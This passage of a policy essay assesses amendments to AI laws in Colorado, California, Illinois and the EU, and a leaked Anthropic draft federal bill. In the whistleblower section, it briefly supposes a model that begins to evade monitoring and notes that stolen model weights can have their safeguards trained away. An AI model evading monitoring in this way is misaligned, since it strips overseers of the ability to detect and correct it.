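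The legislature could have fixed this defect with a few words limiting the law to decisions made in Colorado or about opportunities there. SB 26-189 extends coverage to people whom a business is evaluating for an opportunity in Colorado, such as a Utah resident who applies for a job in Denver. But it still protects Colorado residents, generally without requiring that the decision have any other link to the state. Only the housing clause is limited to property in Colorado. The legislature cut many duties that had little to do with interstate commerce but did not resolve most of this objection.

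SB 26-189 may even have created stronger grounds for a constitutional challenge. It exempts most healthcare organisations from most of its duties, but a healthcare provider qualifies only if it operates from a location in Colorado. If two clinics use the same AI tool to decide which patients to see first, a clinic in Denver is largely exempt, while a clinic in Utah that treats Coloradans by video has to comply. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that favour local businesses. Colorado could fix this by treating both clinics alike.

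### Equal protection and conflict with federal law

On 24 April, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* noted that this was the government's first lawsuit against a state's AI regulation. The Justice Department objected to SB 24-205's requirement that companies prevent disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. It also objected to a related exemption for AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

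The government argued that deployers would face pressure to adjust their systems until racial disparities disappeared. In its words, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that make people classify others by race, and few such laws survive it.

It is less clear that SB 24-205 did this. The law did not order anyone to classify people by race, and its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. Federal employment law has allowed disparate impact claims for decades, and xAI itself cited one against Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants. A court that accepted the government's argument in full would cast doubt on that older law too.

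The narrowest cure would have been to delete the exemption for promoting diversity and add a sentence saying that nobody has to treat individuals differently by race to comply. If the legislature thought a court would still object, it could have limited the duty on race to intentional discrimination. Neither change would have required it to drop protections for older people or people with disabilities, because courts do not apply strict scrutiny to distinctions based on age or disability.

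Conflict with federal law is often the vaguest of the five objections. xAI quoted a December 2025 executive order that criticised SB 24-205 by name, but did not argue in any of its six claims that federal law had displaced the state's. A president's disapproval cannot by itself invalidate a state statute, although Congress could pass a law that does. Repealing SB 24-205 did not end the disapproval. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July 2026, two months after the repeal, that a federal proposal still singled out the law.

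Genuine conflicts between state and federal law tend to be narrow. For example, a federal privacy rule may forbid a hospital from disclosing information that a state law requires it to give a patient. One clause of Colorado's SB 26-189 resolves this by requiring the hospital to follow the federal rule where the two conflict. That clause was enough to fix the problem, but a separate one also exempts healthcare organisations from most of the law, whether or not there is a conflict.

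### What Colorado removed

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists four main removals: the duty of care, deployers' risk management programmes, their impact assessments, and reports to the attorney general. An impact assessment is a written study of how a system might harm the people it judges. Comparing SB 26-189 with the old provisions quoted in xAI's complaint shows several more removals. The table matches each removal with the objection it would answer.

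| Removed | Objection answered | Narrower cure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for promoting diversity | Equal protection | None: this is the narrowest cure | Fix |
| "Substantial factor" test | Vagueness | None: the new definition is enough | Fix |
| Duty of care | Compelled speech, vagueness, equal protection | Limit it to decision-making tools, define its terms and rule out adjustments by race | Mixed |
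| Developers' public statements and reports to the attorney general about discrimination | Compelled speech, vagueness | Require only test results and confirmed incidents | Mixed |
| Deployers' risk programmes and impact assessments | Equal protection, in the federal government's complaint only | Keep them and rule out adjustments by race | Mixed, with a large loss |
| General notice that a person is dealing with AI | Interstate commerce | Limit it to people in Colorado | Mixed |
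| Coverage of legal services | None | Not applicable | Loss |
| Most duties of healthcare organisations | Conflict with federal law, in rare cases | The separate clause on privacy conflicts | Loss |

The "mixed" verdicts assume a court might have accepted the constitutional objection. If a court would have rejected it, the provision had no constitutional defect, and removing it only weakened the bill, unless the removal fixed some other problem.

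The removal of legal services is easy to miss because it is a single omission from a list. SB 24-205 covered important decisions about eight subjects, including legal services, while SB 26-189 covers seven and omits legal services. For example, the old law covered a law firm's use of AI to decide which injured workers to accept as clients, but the new law covers that decision only if it falls under another subject. xAI did not argue that legal services posed any special constitutional problem.

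Impact assessments are a more important case. xAI stated that it was not a deployer and that "only the provisions governing 'developers' are at issue in this action". Even if xAI had won completely, Colorado would not have had to remove the assessments. The federal government objected to deployers monitoring their systems and correcting disparities, but that objection concerns race-conscious corrections. It gives no reason to stop an employer from checking whether a hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants who use screen readers.

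Opponents could have argued that Colorado's required assessments compelled speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not require online businesses to assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material. California's assessments would have required companies to judge which content was harmful. A court could have treated Colorado's differently because they covered tools for making decisions about jobs, loans and other services. A cautious legislature could have required companies to do the tests without writing public reports.

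Removing the general AI notice is also hard to justify as constitutionally necessary. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is a plainly factual disclosure, and xAI challenged this duty only because it applied to Colorado residents wherever they were. The loss may matter less in practice because Colorado passed a separate law on conversational AI in the same session.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit was not the main reason for the rewrite. The governor's working group published a draft that dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination on 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Legislators had already considered a bill in August 2025 that would have repealed most of the law. Businesses' complaints about cost and complexity had driven much of the effort to change it. Those complaints may justify some of the cuts, but they are not constitutional objections.

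### What Colorado kept and added

SB 26-189 keeps several consumer rights in revised form. Deployers must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the AI's role in it. The person can also have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider, although the deployer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

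Developers still have to tell deployers about a tool's training data and limitations, and give them a "general statement" of its "known harmful or inappropriate uses". xAI had attacked almost the same wording in the old law as vague, asking how general the statement had to be. The rewrite kept that wording nearly unchanged but removed impact assessments, which xAI's part of the lawsuit had not challenged.

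Descriptions of the new law as ending exemptions for particular industries are partly true. The old law treated banks as compliant if regulators examined them under suitable rules on AI. SB 26-189 has no equivalent clause and only lets lenders combine its notices with those that federal law already requires. But it does more to accommodate healthcare, insurance, education and medical devices, for which Holland & Knight (2026) describe the old law's accommodations as "absent or underdeveloped".

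The new law also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer when AI contributes to illegal discrimination. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other, and a developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. These rules strengthen the remedy for people who have suffered discrimination, but they don't replace the checks that might have prevented it. A rejected applicant may also struggle to prove a pattern of discrimination if no one had to test for it.

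At least some of the losses were concessions, because the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said in KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), "It's not as much as I would have liked."

### A pause that covered both laws

The judge paused enforcement of both Colorado laws on 27 April, at the parties' request, because nobody opposed the pause and it would save the cost of litigation. He did not rule that the old law was unconstitutional, and he could not have considered whether SB 26-189 was constitutional, because it did not pass until May.

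The pause is therefore no evidence that the rewrite failed to fix the old law's defects. But it weakens one argument for such a drastic rewrite, which is that deeper cuts would bring earlier enforcement. The attorney general would have had to wait just as long if legislators had changed only the diversity exemption and kept the duty of care.

The removals might still help the state later. EPIC suggested that they could make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on those claims. A narrower rewrite might also have done part of this, for example by ending the dispute about the diversity exemption.

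The pause could last well into 2027. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction once the attorney general adopts rules for the new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's deadline of 11 June does not match the order, which counts from the adoption of the rules, not the signing of the law. The rules were still in draft when Crenshaw commented on 26 October, and the docket listed no request for an injunction by mid-November. If the attorney general adopts the rules on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI will have until 29 January to ask for an injunction, and the court will then need time to decide.

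The order also does more than "pause" enforcement, because it prevents the attorney general from acting on any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction. If a company ignores the new law in February and the state wins in June, the attorney general still cannot, under the order as written, penalise the company for what it did in February.

xAI had asked the court to stop Colorado from enforcing the law against xAI. The agreed order contains no such limit, so it protects every developer and deployer. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who had called the old law "really problematic" in 2025, accepted these terms without waiting for the court to impose them. His agreement shows how much a state can lose in a settlement, but it says little about what xAI could have won from a judge.

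### Striking one clause or deleting it in advance

When a court finds part of a law unconstitutional, it does not have to throw out the rest. This is called severability, and each state has its own rules for applying it to state laws. SB 26-189 has no severability clause, but a general Colorado statute keeps the remaining provisions in force unless they are so dependent on the invalid part that the legislature would not have passed them without it, or are too incomplete to work alone.

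One of the cases xAI cited shows how this can defeat a challenger's purpose. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones. Federal law prohibited such calls, but Congress had made an exception for collecting government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exception unconstitutionally favoured one kind of speech, but it struck out the exception and kept the ban, so the groups still could not make their calls.

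A court could have treated Colorado's diversity exemption the same way, striking it and keeping the duty of care, if it decided that the legislature would have wanted the duty without the exemption. The definition of algorithmic discrimination would have been harder to sever. Most of the law's duties depended on it, so striking the whole definition would have left little to enforce.

Severability weakens the case for deleting a provision in advance. Suppose a bill has five independent duties, and one might be unconstitutional. If legislators delete it, four remain. If they keep it and a court strikes it out, the same four remain, and if the court upholds it, all five do. Early deletion therefore gives up a duty that the state might have kept. In *X Corp.*, California lost the disputed reporting requirements but kept other parts of the law.

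If the legislature waits for a court to rule on the defective clause, the court may suspend more than that clause while it decides. A law on catastrophic risk could be frozen in the year it was most needed. The state also has to pay its lawyers, and may have to pay the challenger's. If the doubtful duty adds little protection and the other four depend on it, deleting it can be the better choice. The strength of the case for deletion depends partly on how likely the duty is to survive in court.

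To get an injunction, however, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without one, and that granting one would be fair and in the public interest. In September 2026, a federal court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed the same day. Because the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on its constitutional claim, the ruling does not show whether the ban is constitutional. It does show that a state can keep enforcing a law during a lawsuit.

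The Supreme Court has also made it less likely that a lawsuit will block an AI law for every developer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), it ruled that federal judges generally cannot block a policy for everyone when an order protecting the people who sued would be enough. An injunction for xAI might therefore leave a state free to enforce its law against other developers. But an industry association could sue on behalf of many companies at once, and a state can still agree to a wider pause, as Colorado did.

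Drafters can reduce the danger without deleting the doubtful duty. They can put it in a separate section with its own definitions, so that the other duties still apply if a court strikes it down. They can also write a weaker substitute that takes effect only if a court blocks the original. For example, a bill could require developers to publish their assessment of each catastrophic risk or, if a court blocks that requirement, only their test results.

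## Judging changes justified by feasibility or timing

A duty can be constitutional and fair but still impossible to carry out on the day it starts. For example, a law might require tests that only specialist laboratories can run before anyone has built the laboratories. That is a good reason to amend the law, but most such obstacles are temporary and a deletion is permanent. Three questions help to show whether an amendment goes too far:

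1. Has anyone documented the obstacle?
2. Does the amendment last only as long as the obstacle does?
3. Did its authors try a delay or a clearer standard before deleting the duty?

Suppose a bill requires companies to report incidents through a state website from January, but the state won't finish the website until March. Moving the start date to April is a fix. Deleting the reporting duty is a mixed amendment, because it solves the website problem but also ends reporting in every later year. If the website already works, the same deletion is only a loss.

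California and Illinois faced much the same objection to third-party audits. California deleted the audit requirement from SB 53, while Illinois kept the one in SB 315.

### The audit California planned for 2030

Wiener turned SB 53 into a broad transparency bill in July 2025. His press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, listed duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but no audit. A week later, at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed to add one. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The committee argued in *SB 53* that this required outside checks, and compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams.

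From 1 January 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to report whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety framework, and whether any part of the framework was too unclear to judge. The audit team would have needed a corporate compliance expert and a technical expert in AI safety. A summary would have gone to the attorney general within 30 days.

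The committee already knew about the feasibility objection. People who commented on a draft of the experts' report had complained that the market for outside evaluation was immature, that standards and measurement science were lacking, and that evaluators had difficulty getting access to models. The committee responded by delaying the audits until 2030, which it said would give the market four years to prepare. It also argued that governments should help create useful markets that don't arise on their own. Few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, so this is a strong argument for setting a date in advance.

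The audit requirement lasted about six weeks. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still described "auditing requirements" on 20 August. The committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the amendments entered the text on 2 September, according to FastDemocracy's bill history. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that week that the audit provision was gone.

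### The missing explanation

The official explanation is short. When the privacy committee reviewed the bill again on 11 September, its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed the audit first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee did not say which opponents had objected to the audit, or claim that audits would be impossible in 2030.

Wiener's office added little explanation. His communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had discussed the late changes. On 17 September, Wiener could not recall many of the details, and a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer" questions about the reasons for the amendments. Two days before the Appropriations vote, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported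 that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the tech industry.

Anyone who defends the deletion on feasibility grounds therefore has to rely on the objections made before July. Those objections were documented, but they don't apply well to this audit.

The lack of measurement science matters most when an auditor has to judge how dangerous a model is. SB 53 gave auditors the simpler task of checking whether a company had followed its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. An auditor can compare the biologists' contracts and test records with the release dates without knowing the best way to measure biological risk. The privacy committee overlooked this difference when it wrote that auditors would evaluate whether developers were using appropriate methods, which the bill's text did not require.

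The bill also dealt with access by requiring developers to give auditors any material reasonably necessary for the audit. The remaining problem was the shortage of auditors, but California would have needed only about five audits a year, starting more than four years later. Late amendments had raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the final bill covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

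The deletion also fails the other two parts of the test. It is permanent, and the legislature made it without waiting to see whether the delay it had already adopted would work. If there were still no competent auditors in 2029, legislators could have postponed the requirement again or let a state agency do so.

Deleting the audit requirement was a loss, because its 2030 start date had already addressed the only obstacle that applied. The case for waiting is that legislators may find a bad requirement hard to repeal once auditors make money from it, and that a poor audit could give the public false confidence. A review in 2029 would have dealt with both worries with little downside. The deletion was probably also a concession, given the committee's explanation and Wiener's negotiations, though nobody has shown that the bill would have failed with the audit in it.

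SB 53 still requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. It does not require them to hire outside evaluators. A company that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks the law, but the state may never find out. Transformer pointed out that detection now depends almost entirely on somebody inside the company speaking up.

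### What Illinois shows

TechNet, a technology trade group that had also lobbied on SB 53, made the same kind of objection to Illinois legislators, arguing that no standards existed for the audits in SB 315. The legislature kept the audits, specified the auditors' qualifications and what they had to examine, and set the audits to begin on 1 January 2028.

The lack of standards therefore did not force California to delete its audit requirement. California's July text had also specified auditors' qualifications and the scope of their work. It would have given companies more than four years to prepare, while Illinois gave them about 18 months from the governor's signature. The two laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds for their heaviest duties, so most of the companies that escaped California's audit will probably have to undergo one for Illinois, two years earlier than California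 would have required.

No developer has yet had to complete an audit under Illinois's SB 315, so its passage doesn't show that the audit requirement is workable. In 2028 there may be too few qualified auditors, or they may depend too heavily on the companies that pay them. Illinois also acted a year after California, when the audit market may have been more mature, so its decision doesn't show that the feasibility worries of 2025 were baseless.

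If every company gets its audit on time, that will show only that audits are possible, since an auditor could approve everything. Better evidence that audits work would be auditors finding broken promises, companies correcting them, and few missed violations coming to light later. If developers cannot find auditors in 2028, California's critics of audits will have been partly right, but that would not show that the shortage would have lasted until 2030.

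In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). This shows that the governor who signed SB 53 would accept compulsory AI audits in some form, though it does not prove that frontier audits would work, because the SB 1119 audits check compliance with a different law. Another bill that year, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined who counts as an AI auditor and provided for a state agency to publish safety standards. Legislators who thought the 2030 audits lacked standards could have amended SB 53 to include similar provisions.

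### Other late changes to SB 53

Several other September amendments concerned duties that companies had called impractical. California also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, as the San Francisco Public Press reported, but in the July text the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. For less serious violations, the new maximum was higher than in the July text.

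| Violation by a large developer | July maximum | September maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a report late by mistake and endangers nobody | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowingly ignores its framework, without creating a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowingly creates such a risk by breaking the law, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
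| Does so again | $10 million | $1 million |

The September text tied the amount to the severity of the violation, so the fine for a late report would probably have been far below $1 million. But the amendment made the law stricter for minor mistakes by removing the 30-day period to correct them, which was the July text's best answer to a reasonable complaint about timing. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected in September to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Restoring the 30-day period would have met much of that complaint. The amendment also weakened the law for the worst violations by lowering the maximum fine for repeated dangerous ones, which did not address the complaint.

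The trade groups also complained that companies might not know all the facts about an incident by the 15-day reporting deadline. This is a real difficulty, and the September text dealt with it by letting developers amend their reports later. But the amendments also exempted many incidents from reporting. Under the July text, a developer had to report any unauthorised access to its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The final text requires this only if the access results in death or bodily injury.

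Suppose foreign spies copy a model that can help design a virus, and the company discovers the theft the next day, before anyone is hurt. The July text required the company to report the theft within 15 days, but the final text does not. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. A report is therefore much more useful before anyone is hurt than afterwards. The old wording may have been too broad, since it could have covered an employee who opened the wrong file, but limiting it to theft, copying and deliberate tampering would have fixed that.

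The July text also required a report when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own framework. The September text dropped this duty. A company that has just tested a model against its own threshold already has the information it would need to report, so feasibility cannot explain the deletion.

The case for changing who could update the bill's definitions was better. The July text let the attorney general redefine which developers the bill covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that this would give an office without technical expertise too much power. Under the final text, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the legislature every year. The department has more relevant expertise, but outdated definitions stay in force until legislators pass another bill. Giving the department a limited power to make rules would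 have solved the expertise problem with less delay, so this was a mixed amendment.

### Who lost whistleblower protection

Without an auditor, the state depends more on people inside a company to report problems. Yet amendments made between 2 and 5 September also narrowed whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. The San Francisco Public Press published an investigation of these changes that December.

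The July text protected employees generally, as well as contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who were involved in managing catastrophic risk. It also stopped developers from silencing outside firms that did such work. The final text protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The privacy committee noted that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find dangerous behaviour) had lost protection.

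Some of them still have other legal protection. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report violations of the law, but not contractors. It also does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. The next table combines the two laws.

| Who makes the report | The company violated SB 53 | The company created a catastrophic danger without breaking any law |
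|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for safety risks | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by the general law | Lost protection |
| Contractor, outside tester or board member | Lost protection | Lost protection |

The second row could include an engineer who works on a model's speed and notices that the model has begun to evade monitoring. The third row matters because, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, frontier companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming. A contractor may be the first person to see a model give working instructions for a weapon.

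The newspaper overstated one limit of SB 53's whistleblower protections. It reported that employees are protected only if a problem has already caused death or injury, or if they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison with other laws lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* made a similar criticism. But the requirement of death or injury comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps to determine which employees are covered. A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, can report it even if no one has been hurt. For example, a safety engineer who reports that the company skipped a promised test is protected even if the model turns out to be harmless.

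The newspaper is correct in its main finding that many people lost protection. The reasons it found had nothing to do with feasibility. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another of the bill's sponsors, said that companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that too many protected people might use the rules unfairly. The trade groups argued in September that existing law was enough and the new rules relied on subjective terms.

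Companies do not need new standards or equipment to avoid punishing a contractor. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protect contractors, which suggests the duty is practical. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but the July text limited the risk by protecting only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, not to journalists. It also exempted employees' reports from California's public records law. If those limits were not enough, the drafters could have added a penalty for disclosing secrets unrelated to the danger. Removing protection from whole groups of people was therefore a loss, and Gandhi's account suggests that at least one sponsor accepted it as part of a compromise.

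### The European Union's delay

The European Union also faced missing standards, but it mainly responded by postponing duties. In November 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital rules that included amendments to the AI Act. The main delay concerned "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, lending and policing. The final dates are:

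- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses like these, 16 months later than the original date of 2 August 2026
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, a year later than originally planned

The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

The Commission argued that companies could not prepare properly without technical standards, which turn general requirements such as "accuracy" and "human oversight" into specific procedures. It had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Some national governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the duties had started on time, companies might have paid for compliance systems and soon had to rebuild them.

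Digital rights groups replied that people would spend longer without protection from faulty or discriminatory systems. The standards are also voluntary. Following them gives a company a legal presumption that it complies, but it can meet the act's requirements in other ways. The act also lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late. Critics also worried that the delay would reward companies that had not prepared and encourage them to ask for another.

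The delay does well on the feasibility test. The missed deadline is publicly documented, and the duties remain in the law with a new start date. The Commission first proposed linking that date to the completion of the standards, with the two dates above as the latest allowed. This would have matched the delay more closely to the obstacle, but companies would not have known when to be ready. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, although they may be too early or too late.

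Even this delay has a permanent effect. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Suppose that in early 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants, and never significantly changes its design. Under the original dates, the software would have had to comply from the start, but under the new ones it may never have to. The EU could have avoided this by postponing the duties while keeping August 2026 as the cutoff for the exemption.

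The Commission also proposed removing some duties altogether, and missing standards are a poor justification for those changes. One such duty required providers to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they consider exempt. Companies can register a system without any technical standard, and the public register lets outsiders challenge doubtful claims of exemption. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored this duty in the final text. Another proposal would have replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI training. The old duty was vague, but official examples of suitable training could have clarified it without taking it away from companies.

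## What the proposers of an amendment and the reactions to it reveal

Tech companies and their trade groups complained about several of the duties that California cut from SB 53. Companies have reason to oppose both sensible and badly drafted duties, since both cost them money, so these complaints don't prove that the cuts weakened the bill. A group that has campaigned for a bill usually has little to gain by abandoning it, so its withdrawal of support is stronger evidence that an amendment weakened the bill.

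### Putting numbers on requests and withdrawals

Suppose legislators adopt 200 amendments, of which 100 are legitimate fixes and 100 weaken a bill. Companies asked for 60 of the fixes and 90 of the weakening amendments, so 60% of the 150 amendments they asked for were weakening. In this example, learning that a company asked for an amendment raises the probability that it weakens a bill only from 50% to 60%.

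Suppose advocates withdraw their support over 40 of the losses and 5 of the fixes. Of those 45 amendments, 40 are losses, or about 89%. Advocates put up with most losses in this example, but they so rarely withdraw over a fix that a withdrawal is evidence that the amendment is a loss.

The next table gives the same calculation for two starting points. The 20% column might suit a package that consists mostly of technical corrections.

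| What happens (illustrative) | Share of losses | Share of fixes | Chance of a loss, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company asks for the change | 90% | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Advocates withdraw support | 40% | 5% | 89% | 67% |
| Advocates keep supporting the bill | 60% | 95% | 39% | 14% |

The result for withdrawals depends heavily on the 5% figure. If 20% of fixes led advocates to withdraw, perhaps because they used threats to leave as a bargaining tactic, a withdrawal would raise the probability from 50% to only 67%. Several withdrawals may provide little more evidence than one if the groups follow each other's lead. A group withdraws its support from the whole bill, so its withdrawal doesn't show which clause did the damage unless the group explains why it left.

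An opponent's decision to drop an objection is harder to interpret. The amendment may have fixed the defect the opponent complained about, or removed a duty the opponent never wanted to obey.

### Who changed position on SB 1047

Anthropic is the clearest example of a critic that changed its position. In July 2024, it was willing to support SB 1047 only if the legislature amended the bill. On 21 August, after the amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about the bill because precise testing rules could quickly go out of date.

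Anthropic's change of position doesn't show whether the amendments were fixes. The company had asked both for small repairs, such as removing the testing catch-22, and for much less enforcement before harm occurs. It got some of each, and either could have changed its position.

Most of the prominent opponents still opposed the bill after it was amended. The California Chamber of Commerce still wanted a veto, and OpenAI publicly announced its opposition about a week after Wiener accepted the changes. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI safety, not individual states. No edit to a California bill could have satisfied that objection, so OpenAI's opposition is poor evidence that the amended text was still defective.

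The bill's sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also continued to support it. On the invented numbers, their continued support would lower the probability of a loss to 39%, yet the August package included a large one, the cut in fines before harm. SB 53's sponsors also kept supporting their bill after the legislature deleted the audits. Supporters compare a bill with the likely alternative, so they can dislike an amendment and still want the amended bill to pass.

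### Who left SB 243

Advocates did withdraw support from another California bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, used for friendship or emotional support. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, and Tech Oversight California, which campaigns against the power of large tech companies, dropped their support after amendments late in the 2025 session, objecting to exemptions they considered industry-friendly. Newsom signed the bill that October.

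The enacted text partly supports their complaint. It requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human, but only for users the operator knows are minors. A company can avoid sending many of these reminders by not learning its users' ages. If the worry was that adults would find the reminders annoying, the legislature could have let adults switch them off.

The exemption for chatbots in video games is easier to defend. It covers only bots that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A shopkeeper in a fantasy game who talks only about swords poses little of the danger that Padilla wrote the bill to address, so this exemption is close to a fix. Someone who knew only that two children's safety advocates had stopped supporting the bill might have wrongly concluded that both changes weakened it.

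Common Sense Media also sponsored AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots much more severely than SB 243. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. A group with a rival bill can withdraw its support over a smaller weakening because it has an alternative, and it may hope that withdrawing will help its own bill. Other advocates continued to support SB 243, including Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

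### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Members of Congress could have used the draft to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, so the two texts can be compared like two versions of one bill, even though the draft was not formally an amendment because nobody had introduced it.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for these evaluators. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they assess,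 as long as the amount did not depend on the result. They would also have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Licensing matters because the developer chooses the evaluator. Suppose one firm charges $5 million and asks for months of access, while another charges $1 million and finishes in a week. If both satisfy the law, a developer that wants as little trouble as possible will hire the second, and the first will have to become less demanding or lose business. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted this outcome for Anthropic's draft. His criticism is more credible because he had already made it in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) about Illinois's SB 315, a law that he otherwise praised and that safety advocates liked.

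The June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of tried to address this problem by requiring a federal agency to write rules on licensing auditors, revoking their licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit. But Bullock found a gap in that draft too. A developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then perhaps ignore the auditor's recommendations without penalty.

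The harshest criticism of Anthropic's draft was about the government's power to block a model. The government could use it only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

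For example, an evaluator might report that a model could help people with little training make a deadly virus. The department would have to build a separate case before it could act, while the developer could present evidence of lost revenue and disappointed customers. A judge might still act quickly, but the draft gave the judge more reasons to refuse than to agree.

Calvin, by then general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". In 2024 he had defended the amendments that cut SB 1047's fines, so his anger is more informative than it would be from someone who reacts this way to every loss of enforcement power.

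The two bills were mostly similar on preemption. Both would displace frontier AI laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but leave in place state laws on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's draft was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order restricting a frontier model. The draft did not give the Commerce Department authority to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so with the state laws displaced, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

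Anthropic's draft was stronger in some respects. Hashim credited it with good rules on developers' security and ways of handling containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Bullock had similarly judged the June draft of the Great American AI Act to be the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because of its broad preemption.

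### Imprecise drafting or a deliberate choice

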